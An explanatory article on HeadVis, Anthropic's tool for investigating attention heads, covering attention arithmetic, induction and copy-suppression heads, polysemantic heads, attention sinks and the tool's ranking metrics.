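# HeadVis: Anthropic's Tool for Investigating Attention Heads

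## What HeadVis is and what an attention head computes

HeadVis is an interactive tool for finding out what attention heads do. An attention head is a component of a language model that moves information from some positions in a text to others, and even a small model has a hundred or more. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published HeadVis on May 4, 2026, with a paper by eight researchers (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). The user picks a head, browses passages of ordinary text on which it is active, and then breaks a single connection between two positions into the properties of the text that produce it. The researchers tried the tool on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku: one that matches rhymes, one with three unrelated behaviors, one that helps pick answers, and one that attends from a country to a city outside it. Anthropic's online demonstration includes selected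 heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku and all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google whose weights anyone can download.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model from 2024, much less capable than Anthropic's current ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A head in the older model may have no counterpart in the newer one, so the case studies are best read as examples of what heads can be like.

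HeadVis is a tool for mechanistic interpretability. Training fills a model's matrices with billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure those numbers implement. Researchers in this field try to recover that procedure, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. The formula for attention heads has been public since 2017, but it is much harder to find out what a particular head uses it to do.

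### From tokens to attention weights

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. Layers communicate only through this stream, so layer 20 can use a result that layer 5 added as long as no layer in between erased it.

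These models, called transformers, alternate two kinds of layer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, and its units are called neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream.

The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A head has four learned matrices. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Three of the matrices turn it into shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

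$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together determine how strongly $i$ attends to $j$. The value at $j$ is the content that moves if it does. To get the attention score, the head takes the dot product of query and key (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each:

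$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. In the original transformer, each head's query and key vectors had 64 entries, so a typical dot product would have a magnitude of around 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings it back to around 1. Vaswani and his co-authors suspected that without this step the scores would push the next operation, the softmax, into a range where gradients almost vanish.

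The softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If a query can attend to three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores were eight times as large (16, 8 and 0), the first position would get more than 99.9 percent of the weight. The weights for all queries make up the attention pattern.

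A position's weight depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. Adding a fourth position that also scores 2 lowers the first position's weight from 0.67 to 0.40, even though the first position's score stays the same. Explaining a score is therefore not enough to explain the weight. In models that generate text, a position cannot attend to later positions, because the model sets their scores to minus infinity and the softmax turns those scores into weights of zero.

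Finally the head averages the values using the weights and sends the result through its fourth matrix, $W_O$, which turns it back into a vector of full length:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The model adds this output to the residual stream at position $i$. Many newer models also adjust queries and keys according to their position in the text, which lets distance affect the score.

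### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and his co-authors rearranged this formula into two parts. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends. Leaving the scaling aside, the score is $x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j$, so it depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head moves, by applying the product $W_O W_V$ to the residual stream at the attended position.

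The QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit can be studied separately by treating the attention pattern as given. If the model is run once to record its attention patterns and then again with those patterns held fixed, each head is a linear map in the second run, so doubling the vectors it reads doubles its output.

This structure limits what a single head can compute. For example, a head might attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep". Its OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay", because "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are common phrases. The QK circuit relates "keep" to "in", and the OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind", but no part of the head relates all three words. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in models with a single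 attention layer. Someone who saw only the attention pattern would think the head's behavior was sensible.

### Induction, and how heads combine

The best-understood function of an attention head is induction. Given a sequence A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B, the token that followed A last time, and raises the probability that B comes next. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) shows an induction head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open model with 192 heads. In a passage that keeps repeating the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attends from each token of the name to the token that followed its previous appearance.

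One head cannot do this alone. The key at B comes from the residual stream at B, and at the start that stream holds nothing about the token before it. A second head, in an earlier layer, has to supply the missing fact:

1. At the first B, an earlier head attends one position back, to A. It adds a vector to the residual stream at B that means "the previous token was A". Researchers call this a previous-token head.
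2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from "the current token is A".
3. The key at B now contains "the previous token was A". The induction head's QK circuit gives a high score to exactly this match, so most of the weight lands on B.
4. The OV circuit reads "the current token is B" and writes a vector that makes B more likely as the next token.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah uses a compact notation for what attention heads compute. For any property X, prev(X) means that X held at the previous token, and say(X) pushes the model to produce X next. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key, and its OV circuit turns X into say(X).

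Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. Induction uses K-composition, in which the earlier head's output enters the later head's key. In Q-composition, the output enters the query. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the output enters the value and changes what the later head moves, so the pair acts like a single head that moves information in two steps. In the small two-layer model that Elhage and his co-authors analyzed, only K-composition was significant, and all of it came from a single first-layer head that mostly attended to the previous token.

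They tested the induction account by giving the model a string of random tokens, repeated three times. The tokens had no usual neighbors, so patterns learned from English could not help, yet the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. A passage from a well-known novel had suggested the same behavior, but they said that one passage could not show how a head behaves in general.

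### Features, and units with several jobs

In steps 1 to 4, phrases such as "the previous token was A" stand for vectors inside the model. Researchers call such a vector a feature, meaning a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) that corresponds to a recognizable property. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". At the first "Sally" they found features for the name itself, for "the last token was Aunt", and for the name of an aunt or uncle. The heads that carried "Sally" forward responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which is looser than literal induction.

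To find features, researchers train a second model called a sparse dictionary. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very long list:

$$x \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + \cdots$$

Each $f$ is a feature and each $a$ measures how active it is. The $a$'s are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero on any one token. The most common kind of dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, but for HeadVis Anthropic used a related kind, a crosscoder with 10 million features. The sum never matches the activation exactly, so features can't explain some of what a head reads.

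Dictionaries became popular because the model's own units looked hard to read. A unit is polysemantic if it has several unrelated behaviors and monosemantic if it has one. A famous example of a polysemantic unit is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three properties as directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. When one property is present at strength 1, a later layer that checks for either of the others gets −0.5 instead of 0. This error does little harm if the properties rarely occur together, but each neuron now responds to more than one property.

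Some researchers now doubt that neurons are as tangled as this picture suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the field's best-known cases, and that architectural flaws and weak tools explain most of the apparent mess in the early image model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons in language models contribute to the output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. Both works are about neurons, and attention heads need separate evidence, partly because a head has capacity that a neuron lacks.

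### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can read or write. A neuron has rank one because it reads a single number from the residual stream and writes along a single direction. A head whose queries and keys have 64 entries can compare up to 64 independent properties of one position with 64 of another. It can usually write in as many directions as there are entries in its value vectors.

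Kamath and his co-authors have an example in which one direction is not enough. Their prompt mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sue". Two matches contributed to the attention scores, each independent of the other:

| | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | strong | weak |
| **Query: "name of an aunt or uncle"** | weak | strong |

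A head of rank one could not produce this table. Its score is one number from the query position times one number from the key position. The product of the two strong entries therefore uses the same four numbers as the product of the other two entries, so the products are equal and the other two entries can't both be near zero. The table needs a rank of at least 2, and Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification of what they saw.

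*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) splits the query, key and value matrices of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, into separate directions and uses an automatic method to describe the top three from each matrix. It found several interpretations within single heads. This is consistent with what rank would suggest, but it doesn't show whether those directions are separate jobs or parts of one.

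Rank also changes what polysemanticity means. A neuron with two meanings writes both along the same direction, so later layers can distinguish them only by also using other neurons, which amounts to superposition. A head with two behaviors can write them along different directions, so a later layer can distinguish them from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition.

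### Why a head is harder to display than a neuron

Researchers typically study a neuron or a feature by running the model over a large body of text, collecting the passages where the unit is most active, and coloring each token by its activation. Skimming twenty passages often suggests what the unit responds to. HeadVis aims to do the same for attention heads. The HeadVis paper gives three reasons why this is harder: heads have high rank, they join two circuits, and they act across a whole context.

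Any single color scale loses information about an attention head because the head has rank greater than one. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so one number per token captures nearly everything about what it does on a given passage. In a head, two equally strong connections can come from different matches between query and key and can carry different content.

Because a head has two circuits, a picture of its attention pattern shows where the head attends but not what it moves, which may be next to nothing. For example, an induction head that finds no earlier copy of the current token attends to the first token of the text and does nothing, yet a plain display shows a large weight on that first token. Elhage and his co-authors therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position, so that their diagrams showed how much the head moved from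 each position.

The number of connections also makes heads hard to interpret. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, a neuron produces 1,000 activations, while a head produces 500,500 weights, one for each pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position. Most are close to zero, but a reader does not know in advance which ones matter, and the relevant pair may be hundreds of tokens apart. Because of composition, the head may also be responding to something other than the visible word. In the induction example, the key at B matches because of A, which a reader could not tell from the word B.

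Even a perfect display of an attention head may not be enough for a person to understand it. In a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, Elhage and his co-authors could write out each head completely, as tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, the OV table of one head has about 2.5 billion entries. Anyone can look up any entry, and every step of the computation is known. They still hesitated to say they fully understood the model, because nobody could keep that much in mind.

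Researchers have access to the numbers, but they also want a description of the head that is short and precise enough that a new passage could contradict it. "This head performs literal induction" is such a description. Researchers can use it to predict where the head will attend on untested text, including random tokens, and what it will copy from there. Few heads in a working language model have a description that good. A candidate may fit the passages where the head is most active but fail on ordinary ones, or predict the attention pattern but miss what the head writes. Switching the head off is not enough to establish what it does either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head that serves several functions can show that it is important without showing which function made it so.

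## Heads tested on one task and then on ordinary text

Most named attention heads got their names from a single task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* describes the usual procedure. Researchers pick a task, find the heads that matter for it, often by removing heads and measuring how much performance drops, and name those heads after the task or their attention pattern. In 2023 several groups examined what else heads with a known behavior did. Some heads had other, unrelated behaviors, while for others the behavior seen on the task was one instance of a more general one. Findings like these led Anthropic to build HeadVis. Luger and colleagues report that a head's behavior across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

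### Heads with unrelated behaviors

When a successor head attends to "Monday", it makes "Tuesday" more likely as the next token. In 2023, researchers described these heads and traced the behavior through the weights. The vector for "Monday" passes through the first MLP layer and then the head's OV circuit, and the result favors "Tuesday". The researchers also ran the heads on text from the models' training data. The heads did help the models continue sequences there, but they also copied earlier tokens, compared numbers and produced acronyms, a behavior the weekday example gave no reason to expect.

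Another group found a similar mixture while studying how a four-layer transformer without MLP layers completes the documentation of Python functions. One second-layer head attended to the previous few tokens in some parts of a prompt and performed induction in others. The group then recorded the head's attention on 5,000 passages of web text and code, which gave about 5 million query positions. An automatic rule assigned a behavior to a position only if that behavior accounted for at least 95 percent of the attention pattern. Attention to the previous few tokens was the most common result. Many positions fit none of the categories, including a frequent case in which the head attended from an indented new line to an earlier line with a larger indentation.

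An attention pattern doesn't show whether the model uses the information the head moves. To test this, the group wrote code-like prompts for three of the behaviors, giving each prompt an obvious next token. At the position where the behavior should occur, they forced the head to attend only to the marker at the start of the text.

| Behavior | Prompts | Correct top prediction, normal head | Correct top prediction, redirected head | Average probability of the correct token |
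|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Larger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous few tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting the head at other positions made little difference. Any one row of this table would have been good evidence for calling the head an "induction head" or an "indentation head", but either name would have left out most of what the group saw. Because the prompts came from a few templates, these numbers don't measure how often each behavior occurs in ordinary code.

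Later surveys suggest that such heads are common. In 2024 researchers examined every head in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, using the features that sparse autoencoders found in the heads' outputs. They estimated that at least 90 percent of the heads have several unrelated roles, and listed 14 that might have only one. Their annotator mostly didn't know which heads earlier studies had named, yet found induction heads, previous-token heads and successor heads again. So the older names described real behavior, even where they covered only part of what a head does.

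*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examined a much larger and newer model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. The study scored 192 heads from six layers on 95 varied English sentences. Each head received eight scores, for behaviors such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. The study counted a head as having a single function if any of its scores was more than 1.5 times the average for those layers, and 38 heads (about 20 percent) passed. This test is imprecise because a head that passes may do something else on text unlike the 95 sentences, and the eight scores may not measure the single function of a head that fails.

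*Head Pursuit* (2025) found that heads often do specialize in producing words from a narrow area of meaning, both in language models and in models that also process images. Reversing the contribution of the relevant heads damaged performance on related tasks, and strengthening it made the model produce more of the corresponding attributes. These results count against the idea that a typical head is just a jumble of unrelated functions. They are still compatible with the surveys above because they concern what heads write, and a head could write mostly about one subject while attending to words for several different reasons.

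### Heads whose task was a special case

The best-documented example of a general behavior behind a task-specific one comes from a test of grammar. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and should continue with "John". Earlier researchers found heads in GPT-2 Small that copy "John" to the output. They also found "negative heads", which consistently lower the probability of the right name. These were puzzling because, judged by this task alone, they only make the model worse.

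McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what one of these heads, number 10.7, does on ordinary text. Their example is "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token is "love", a word already in the text.
2. The head attends from "and" back to "love".
3. It lowers the probability of "love", which leaves more for "war".

They call this copy suppression. It usually improves the model's predictions, because copying a recent word is often a bad guess. In the grammar task, the right answer is a word that has already appeared and that other heads are copying, so copy suppression makes the model less likely to predict it, though not by enough to change the model's first choice.

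Most studies of heads have much less evidence than this one. McDougall and his co-authors first looked at passages from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions that the head affected most, and 80 percent of the sample met their definition of copy suppression. That left open what the head does in the other 95 percent of predictions, so they also examined the weights. For about 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For about 96 percent, a query that contains the prediction of a token matches that token's key better than any other key. These two checks use simplified inputs, but they cover the whole vocabulary and don't depend on the choice of passages.

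Finally, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed across OpenWebText. They compared this with the change from deleting the head's direct contribution to the output altogether:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only copy suppression remains}}{\text{average change when nothing remains}}$$

The head scored 76.9 percent. If copy suppression were all it did, the numerator would be zero and the score would be 100 percent. The score was 95.2 percent when the researchers restricted only where the head attends, and 81.1 percent when they restricted only what it writes, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes. They also could not say exactly when the head suppresses copying or how strongly.

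Head 10.7 also suppresses copying on repeated strings of random tokens, so the behavior doesn't depend on names or grammar. When a token recurs, the head lowers the probability of the token that followed it last time, which is the opposite of what an induction head does. It does this more than any other head in GPT-2 Small, and it also ranked first for copy suppression on the grammar task. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can seem to use a method specific to one task when it is actually doing something broader.

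Later work has widened the account of induction in a similar way. The original induction heads match tokens literally and copy them one at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words, even those split into several tokens. These heads work in parallel with the literal ones and are responsible for tasks such as translating single words, where the meaning stays the same but the tokens change. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. Some of the middle-layer heads match a word with its translation or opposite, and others match the first item of one list with the first item of another.

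In this newer view, literal induction is one of several kinds of induction. The classic test with repeated random tokens can miss the other kinds. Random tokens have no translations or opposites, so a head that matches by meaning may look inactive on them.

### Multiple-choice heads in Chinchilla

Sometimes a more general description of what a head does fits only partly. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. On six subjects from a standard exam benchmark, 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80 percent of the direct effect favoring the correct letter. To check that these 45 components mattered, the researchers recorded the components' activations on one question and inserted them while the model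 answered another. The model then mostly gave the first question's answer.

The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The researchers wanted to know how these heads find the letter. The heads could identify it by the letters A, B, C and D themselves, or by its position in a list, such as "third item", in which case they might do the same for lists in general.

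They found that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to preserve the heads' performance on normal questions. They then changed the questions to see what these dimensions represent. Replacing the line breaks between answers with periods or semicolons made no significant difference. When the labels were random capital letters (O, E, B, P, for example), the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla did badly. The heads therefore seem to rely partly on list position and partly on something specific to A, B, C and D.

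Lieberum and colleagues tested the heads only on multiple-choice questions and state that they have no evidence about what the heads do in general text. Their result therefore doesn't show that the heads also number the items of ordinary lists. Anthropic also used multiple-choice questions to find a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers later looked at that head on ordinary text, none of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question.

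### Why a narrow test misleads

A task test includes only inputs that can reveal one behavior. Multiple-choice questions don't call for acronyms, so a head that also produces acronyms will look the same in the test as one that doesn't. Removing the head doesn't solve this, because researchers still measure the damage only on the chosen task. Researchers then give the head a name that describes it as a whole, even though they tested it on only one task.

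Suppose a head is strongly active 1,000,000 times in a large body of text, and 100 of those cases (1 in 10,000) are answers to multiple-choice questions. A researcher writes 500 multiple-choice questions. The head attends to the correct letter in 490 of them, and removing it cuts the model's accuracy from 90 percent to 40 percent. These results are strong and would replicate.

In the experiment, the head attends to the correct letter in 98 percent of multiple-choice questions. But it is answering a multiple-choice question only 0.01 percent of the time it is active, whereas the name "multiple-choice head" suggests that it usually is. Writing 5,000 more questions would make the 98 percent figure more precise but would not show what the head is doing in the other 999,900 cases. Those might all be instances of one broader behavior, as with head 10.7, or a mixture, as in the four-layer model.

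The experiment shows that the head matters for multiple-choice questions, and controlled changes to the prompts can also show how the head finds the answer. But it can't show that the head does nothing else, or that a single head is the right unit to assign a function to. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that one function may be spread over several heads while each of those heads takes part in other functions. It is hard to tell these possibilities apart in a real language model because nobody knows in advance what the underlying computations are.

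### How broad samples mislead

The obvious remedy is to look at the head on ordinary text, but the same imaginary head shows what can go wrong. If the researcher reads 20 of its active cases at random, the chance of seeing even one multiple-choice question is about 0.2 percent:

$$1 - 0.9999^{20} \approx 0.002$$

The researcher would have to read about 30,000 cases for a 95 percent chance. A random sample is good for finding a head's common behaviors and estimating their frequency, but it will usually miss rare ones.

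Researchers tend to read the strongest cases instead of random ones, which creates another problem. If the 100 multiple-choice cases are the head's strongest, they fill the list of top 20 examples, and the head looks specialized again. If they are only of average strength, they will almost certainly be missing from the list. The list would be completely different even though the head answers multiple-choice questions equally often in both situations.

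Top examples can also suggest a pattern that is mostly a product of the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's last layer represents a sentence with 768 numbers. The researchers called each number a neuron and listed the sentences for which it was highest. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each list had an obvious theme, so a researcher who saw only one would probably have been confident about what the neuron represents.

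Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Pairs of annotators looked at lists of ten top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and agreed that there was a pattern in 20 of them. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The annotators did just as well with random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, agreeing on a pattern in 27 of 33. For lists of random sentences, they agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29. An obvious pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

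Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ from one dataset to the next. Nearby sentences in that space tend to be alike, so the ten most extreme ones often have something in common whatever the direction means. People are also quick to see patterns. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 lists, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 lists. Still, for about 2 percent of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce.

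That study did not cover attention heads, which give the reader more to check because each example shows which position attends to which. But the dataset and annotator problems would apply to heads too. "Ordinary text" is always a particular mixture of web pages, books and code, and a head that looks simple on one mixture may not look simple on another. Bolukbasi and his co-authors recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

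A broad survey can reveal behaviors that nobody thought to test for, and it can show that a description is too narrow. It can't show by itself that the model uses what the head does, so the group with the four-layer model followed its survey with an intervention. The work on head 10.7 instead started with an oddity in one task, then produced a precise description and measured the behavior across ordinary text. For rare behaviors, starting with a task may be the only option. Someone who browsed the top examples of Anthropic's answer-selecting head would not have guessed that it answers multiple-choice questions.

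## What the tool measures, displays and leaves out

HeadVis uses a script that runs the model once over a dataset of ordinary text and saves what each head did. The researcher then browses the results on a web page called the frontend. A server can add results the script didn't save, such as a head's attention on a new sentence. Luger and colleagues released working code for the frontend, but only specifications for the script and the server. Their example uses GPT-2 and OpenWebText. Suppose a researcher wants to know what head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 does.

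### From a dataset to a few files

The script runs each passage through the model and records the head's attention pattern. It takes the largest weight in that pattern as the passage's activation. It then divides the passages by activation into ten groups called deciles, numbered from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), and saves a sample from each.

Sampling from every decile helps correct for misleading top examples. If a head seems to copy names in decile 10 but does something else in decile 6, "copies names" is too narrow a description. But each passage is ranked by its single strongest connection, so a passage with one weight of 0.9 ranks above another with fifty weights of 0.8. Passages where the head spreads its attention over many positions will therefore have low activations, however common they are. Rare behaviors can still be missing from all ten samples.

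Complete attention patterns would make the files very large. The script therefore keeps only the largest few weights for each query, or only those above a threshold. It stores each weight with one number that encodes its place in the pattern. In a passage of $n$ tokens, with positions counted from 0, the weight from query $q$ to key $k$ has the index

$$\text{index} = q \times n + k$$

In a 12-token passage, the weight from position 9 to position 6 has index 9 × 12 + 6 = 114. Dividing 114 by 12 gives 9 with remainder 6, the two original positions. If the script keeps ten weights per query, a 1,000-token passage needs at most 10,000 entries instead of 500,500.

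Discarding small weights can hide diffuse attention. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 200 positions gives each a weight of 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the script would discard all 200 weights, and the head would look inactive.

The script also summarizes the head across passages. A histogram shows how far apart the head's queries and keys usually are, so a previous-token head has a tall bar at a distance of one. Two lists, one for queries and one for keys, show the tokens with the highest average attention. If both lists are mostly place names, the head probably has something to do with places, but the lists don't show which places it connects or why.

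### Why position 0 does not count

The frontend skips the first row and first column of the attention pattern when computing the largest weight, and users' own scripts should do the same. The first row holds the weights of the token at position 0, which has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its weight on itself is always 1. If this weight counted, every passage would have the maximum activation.

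The first column holds the weights that later positions give to position 0. Luger and colleagues don't give a reason for skipping it, but attention sinks would explain the choice. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention even though it usually means little. Because the softmax makes each query's weights sum to 1, a head must still attend somewhere when no token is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term, argues that this attention goes to the first few tokens because every later position can attend to them. In its experiments, small models trained with an extra learned token at the start of every text made stable predictions on long streams by keeping only that token and the most recent ones, while an ordinary model needed several initial tokens as well as the recent ones.

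Sinks take up most of the attention in some models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, puts almost 80 percent of its attention on the start-of-text marker in a typical prompt. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, about 94 percent of heads give position 0 a weight above 0.3, according to Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*. When they removed the start marker, so that an ordinary word came first, the figure fell only to 89 percent, and nearly all of the drop was in the first two layers. They explain how the model recognizes position 0 without the marker:

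1. Position 0 attends only to itself, so each head's output there comes from a single value vector. Later positions average several value vectors, which partly cancel out. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output has an average length of 0.87 at position 0 and 0.59 at position 64.
2. The first two MLP layers pick up this difference and add a very large vector at position 0. It points in nearly the same direction whatever the text is.
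3. Heads in later layers can then attend to position 0 by producing queries that match this direction.

A head that attends to a sink usually moves very little information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has much shorter value vectors than other tokens. Its keys are also short, but the angle between them and the queries is small enough to produce high attention scores.

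Barbero and colleagues give a clear example from Gemma 7B, a Google model. One head in its first layer attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe. They argue that idle heads are useful because too much mixing between positions would make the vectors there too similar. Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt affected the vectors at other positions much more when they had removed the start marker.

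Counting position 0 would spoil a ranking by largest weight. Suppose head 5 gives position 0 a weight of 0.95 when idle and gives a real match 0.7. If position 0 counted, the top passages would be those in which the head was most idle at some position. With position 0 excluded, a passage with a real match has an activation of 0.7 and rises to the top.

Skipping position 0 doesn't remove every sink. Peng and colleagues note that sinks can also form on later tokens, including punctuation, and HeadVis still counts those. Including the start marker in a user's script can also make a large difference. In Mistral 7B, which uses an attention window that moves along the text, removing the marker cut the share of heads with a sink at position 0 from 87 percent to 2 percent.

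The skipped weights may also be informative. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites a recent argument that the sink carries structured, global information that affects the model's output. If so, HeadVis's ranking leaves out part of what some heads do.

### Metrics for finding a head

The researcher in the example already had a head in mind. Usually the problem is to find an interesting one among hundreds or thousands, so the script gives every head a set of scores. Most are simple calculations on the attention pattern, and three use the attention scores before the softmax. In their standard forms, three of the main metrics are:

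| Metric | Calculation, averaged over queries $i$ | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | $A_{i,\,i-1}$ | The head attends one position back |
| Self-attention | $A_{i,\,i}$ | The head attends to its own position |
| Entropy | $-\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$ | The head spreads its attention widely |

Entropy is zero when one position gets all the weight. With three positions, it is highest, at ln 3 (about 1.10), when each gets a third. The weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give about 0.83. Low entropy alone doesn't show that a head is precise, because a head that sends nearly all its attention to a sink also has low entropy.

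The induction score measures how much attention a head gives to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Luger and colleagues define it as the average weight over all query-key pairs of this kind. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, then

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} A_{ij}, \qquad P = \{(i,j) : j \le i,\; t_{j-1} = t_i\}$$

Here $P$ is the set of literal matches and $|P|$ is the number of pairs in it. Take the text "the red door and the red car and the blue van", with a start marker at position 0 and the words at positions 1 to 11. It contains five such pairs. The weights are invented:

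| Query | Earlier copy | Key | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (5) | the (1) | red (2) | 0.90 |
| red (6) | red (2) | door (3) | 0.80 |
| and (8) | and (4) | the (5) | 0.70 |
| the (9) | the (1) | red (2) | 0.45 |
| the (9) | the (5) | red (6) | 0.45 |

The weights add up to 3.30, so the score is 3.30 / 5 = 0.66. "Blue" and "van" have no earlier copies, so they do not count. Even a perfect induction head could score only 0.8 on this text, because the last two pairs share a query and their weights can't add up to more than 1. Common words repeat often in ordinary text, so the score is better for comparing heads on the same dataset than for deciding whether a head is an induction head.

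Suppose the passage continues in French, and at "rouge" the head attends to "door", the word that followed "red". This is induction by meaning, a looser form of induction that Luger and colleagues include under fuzzy induction. "Rouge" and "red" are different tokens, so the pair is not in $P$. Even if the head gave the pair a weight of 1, the score would not change. A head that only matches translations could therefore have a score near zero.

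HeadVis calculates its induction score on ordinary text, unlike the classic test, which uses random tokens. Ordinary text contains fuzzy matches, but the formula still leaves them out. In a comment on the LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher describes a different approach. The researcher's group replaced the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 Small depended on distant context despite having low induction scores. This test can detect a head that uses earlier text in an unexpected way, but it doesn't show what the head responds to.

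### What the researcher sees

HeadVis opens with a scatter plot in which each point is a head. The researcher can choose what the axes and color represent, such as layer, head number or any of the metrics. When the plot shows induction score against layer, literal induction heads stand out because of their high scores. Heads with extreme values often do something interpretable, so they are a good place to start.

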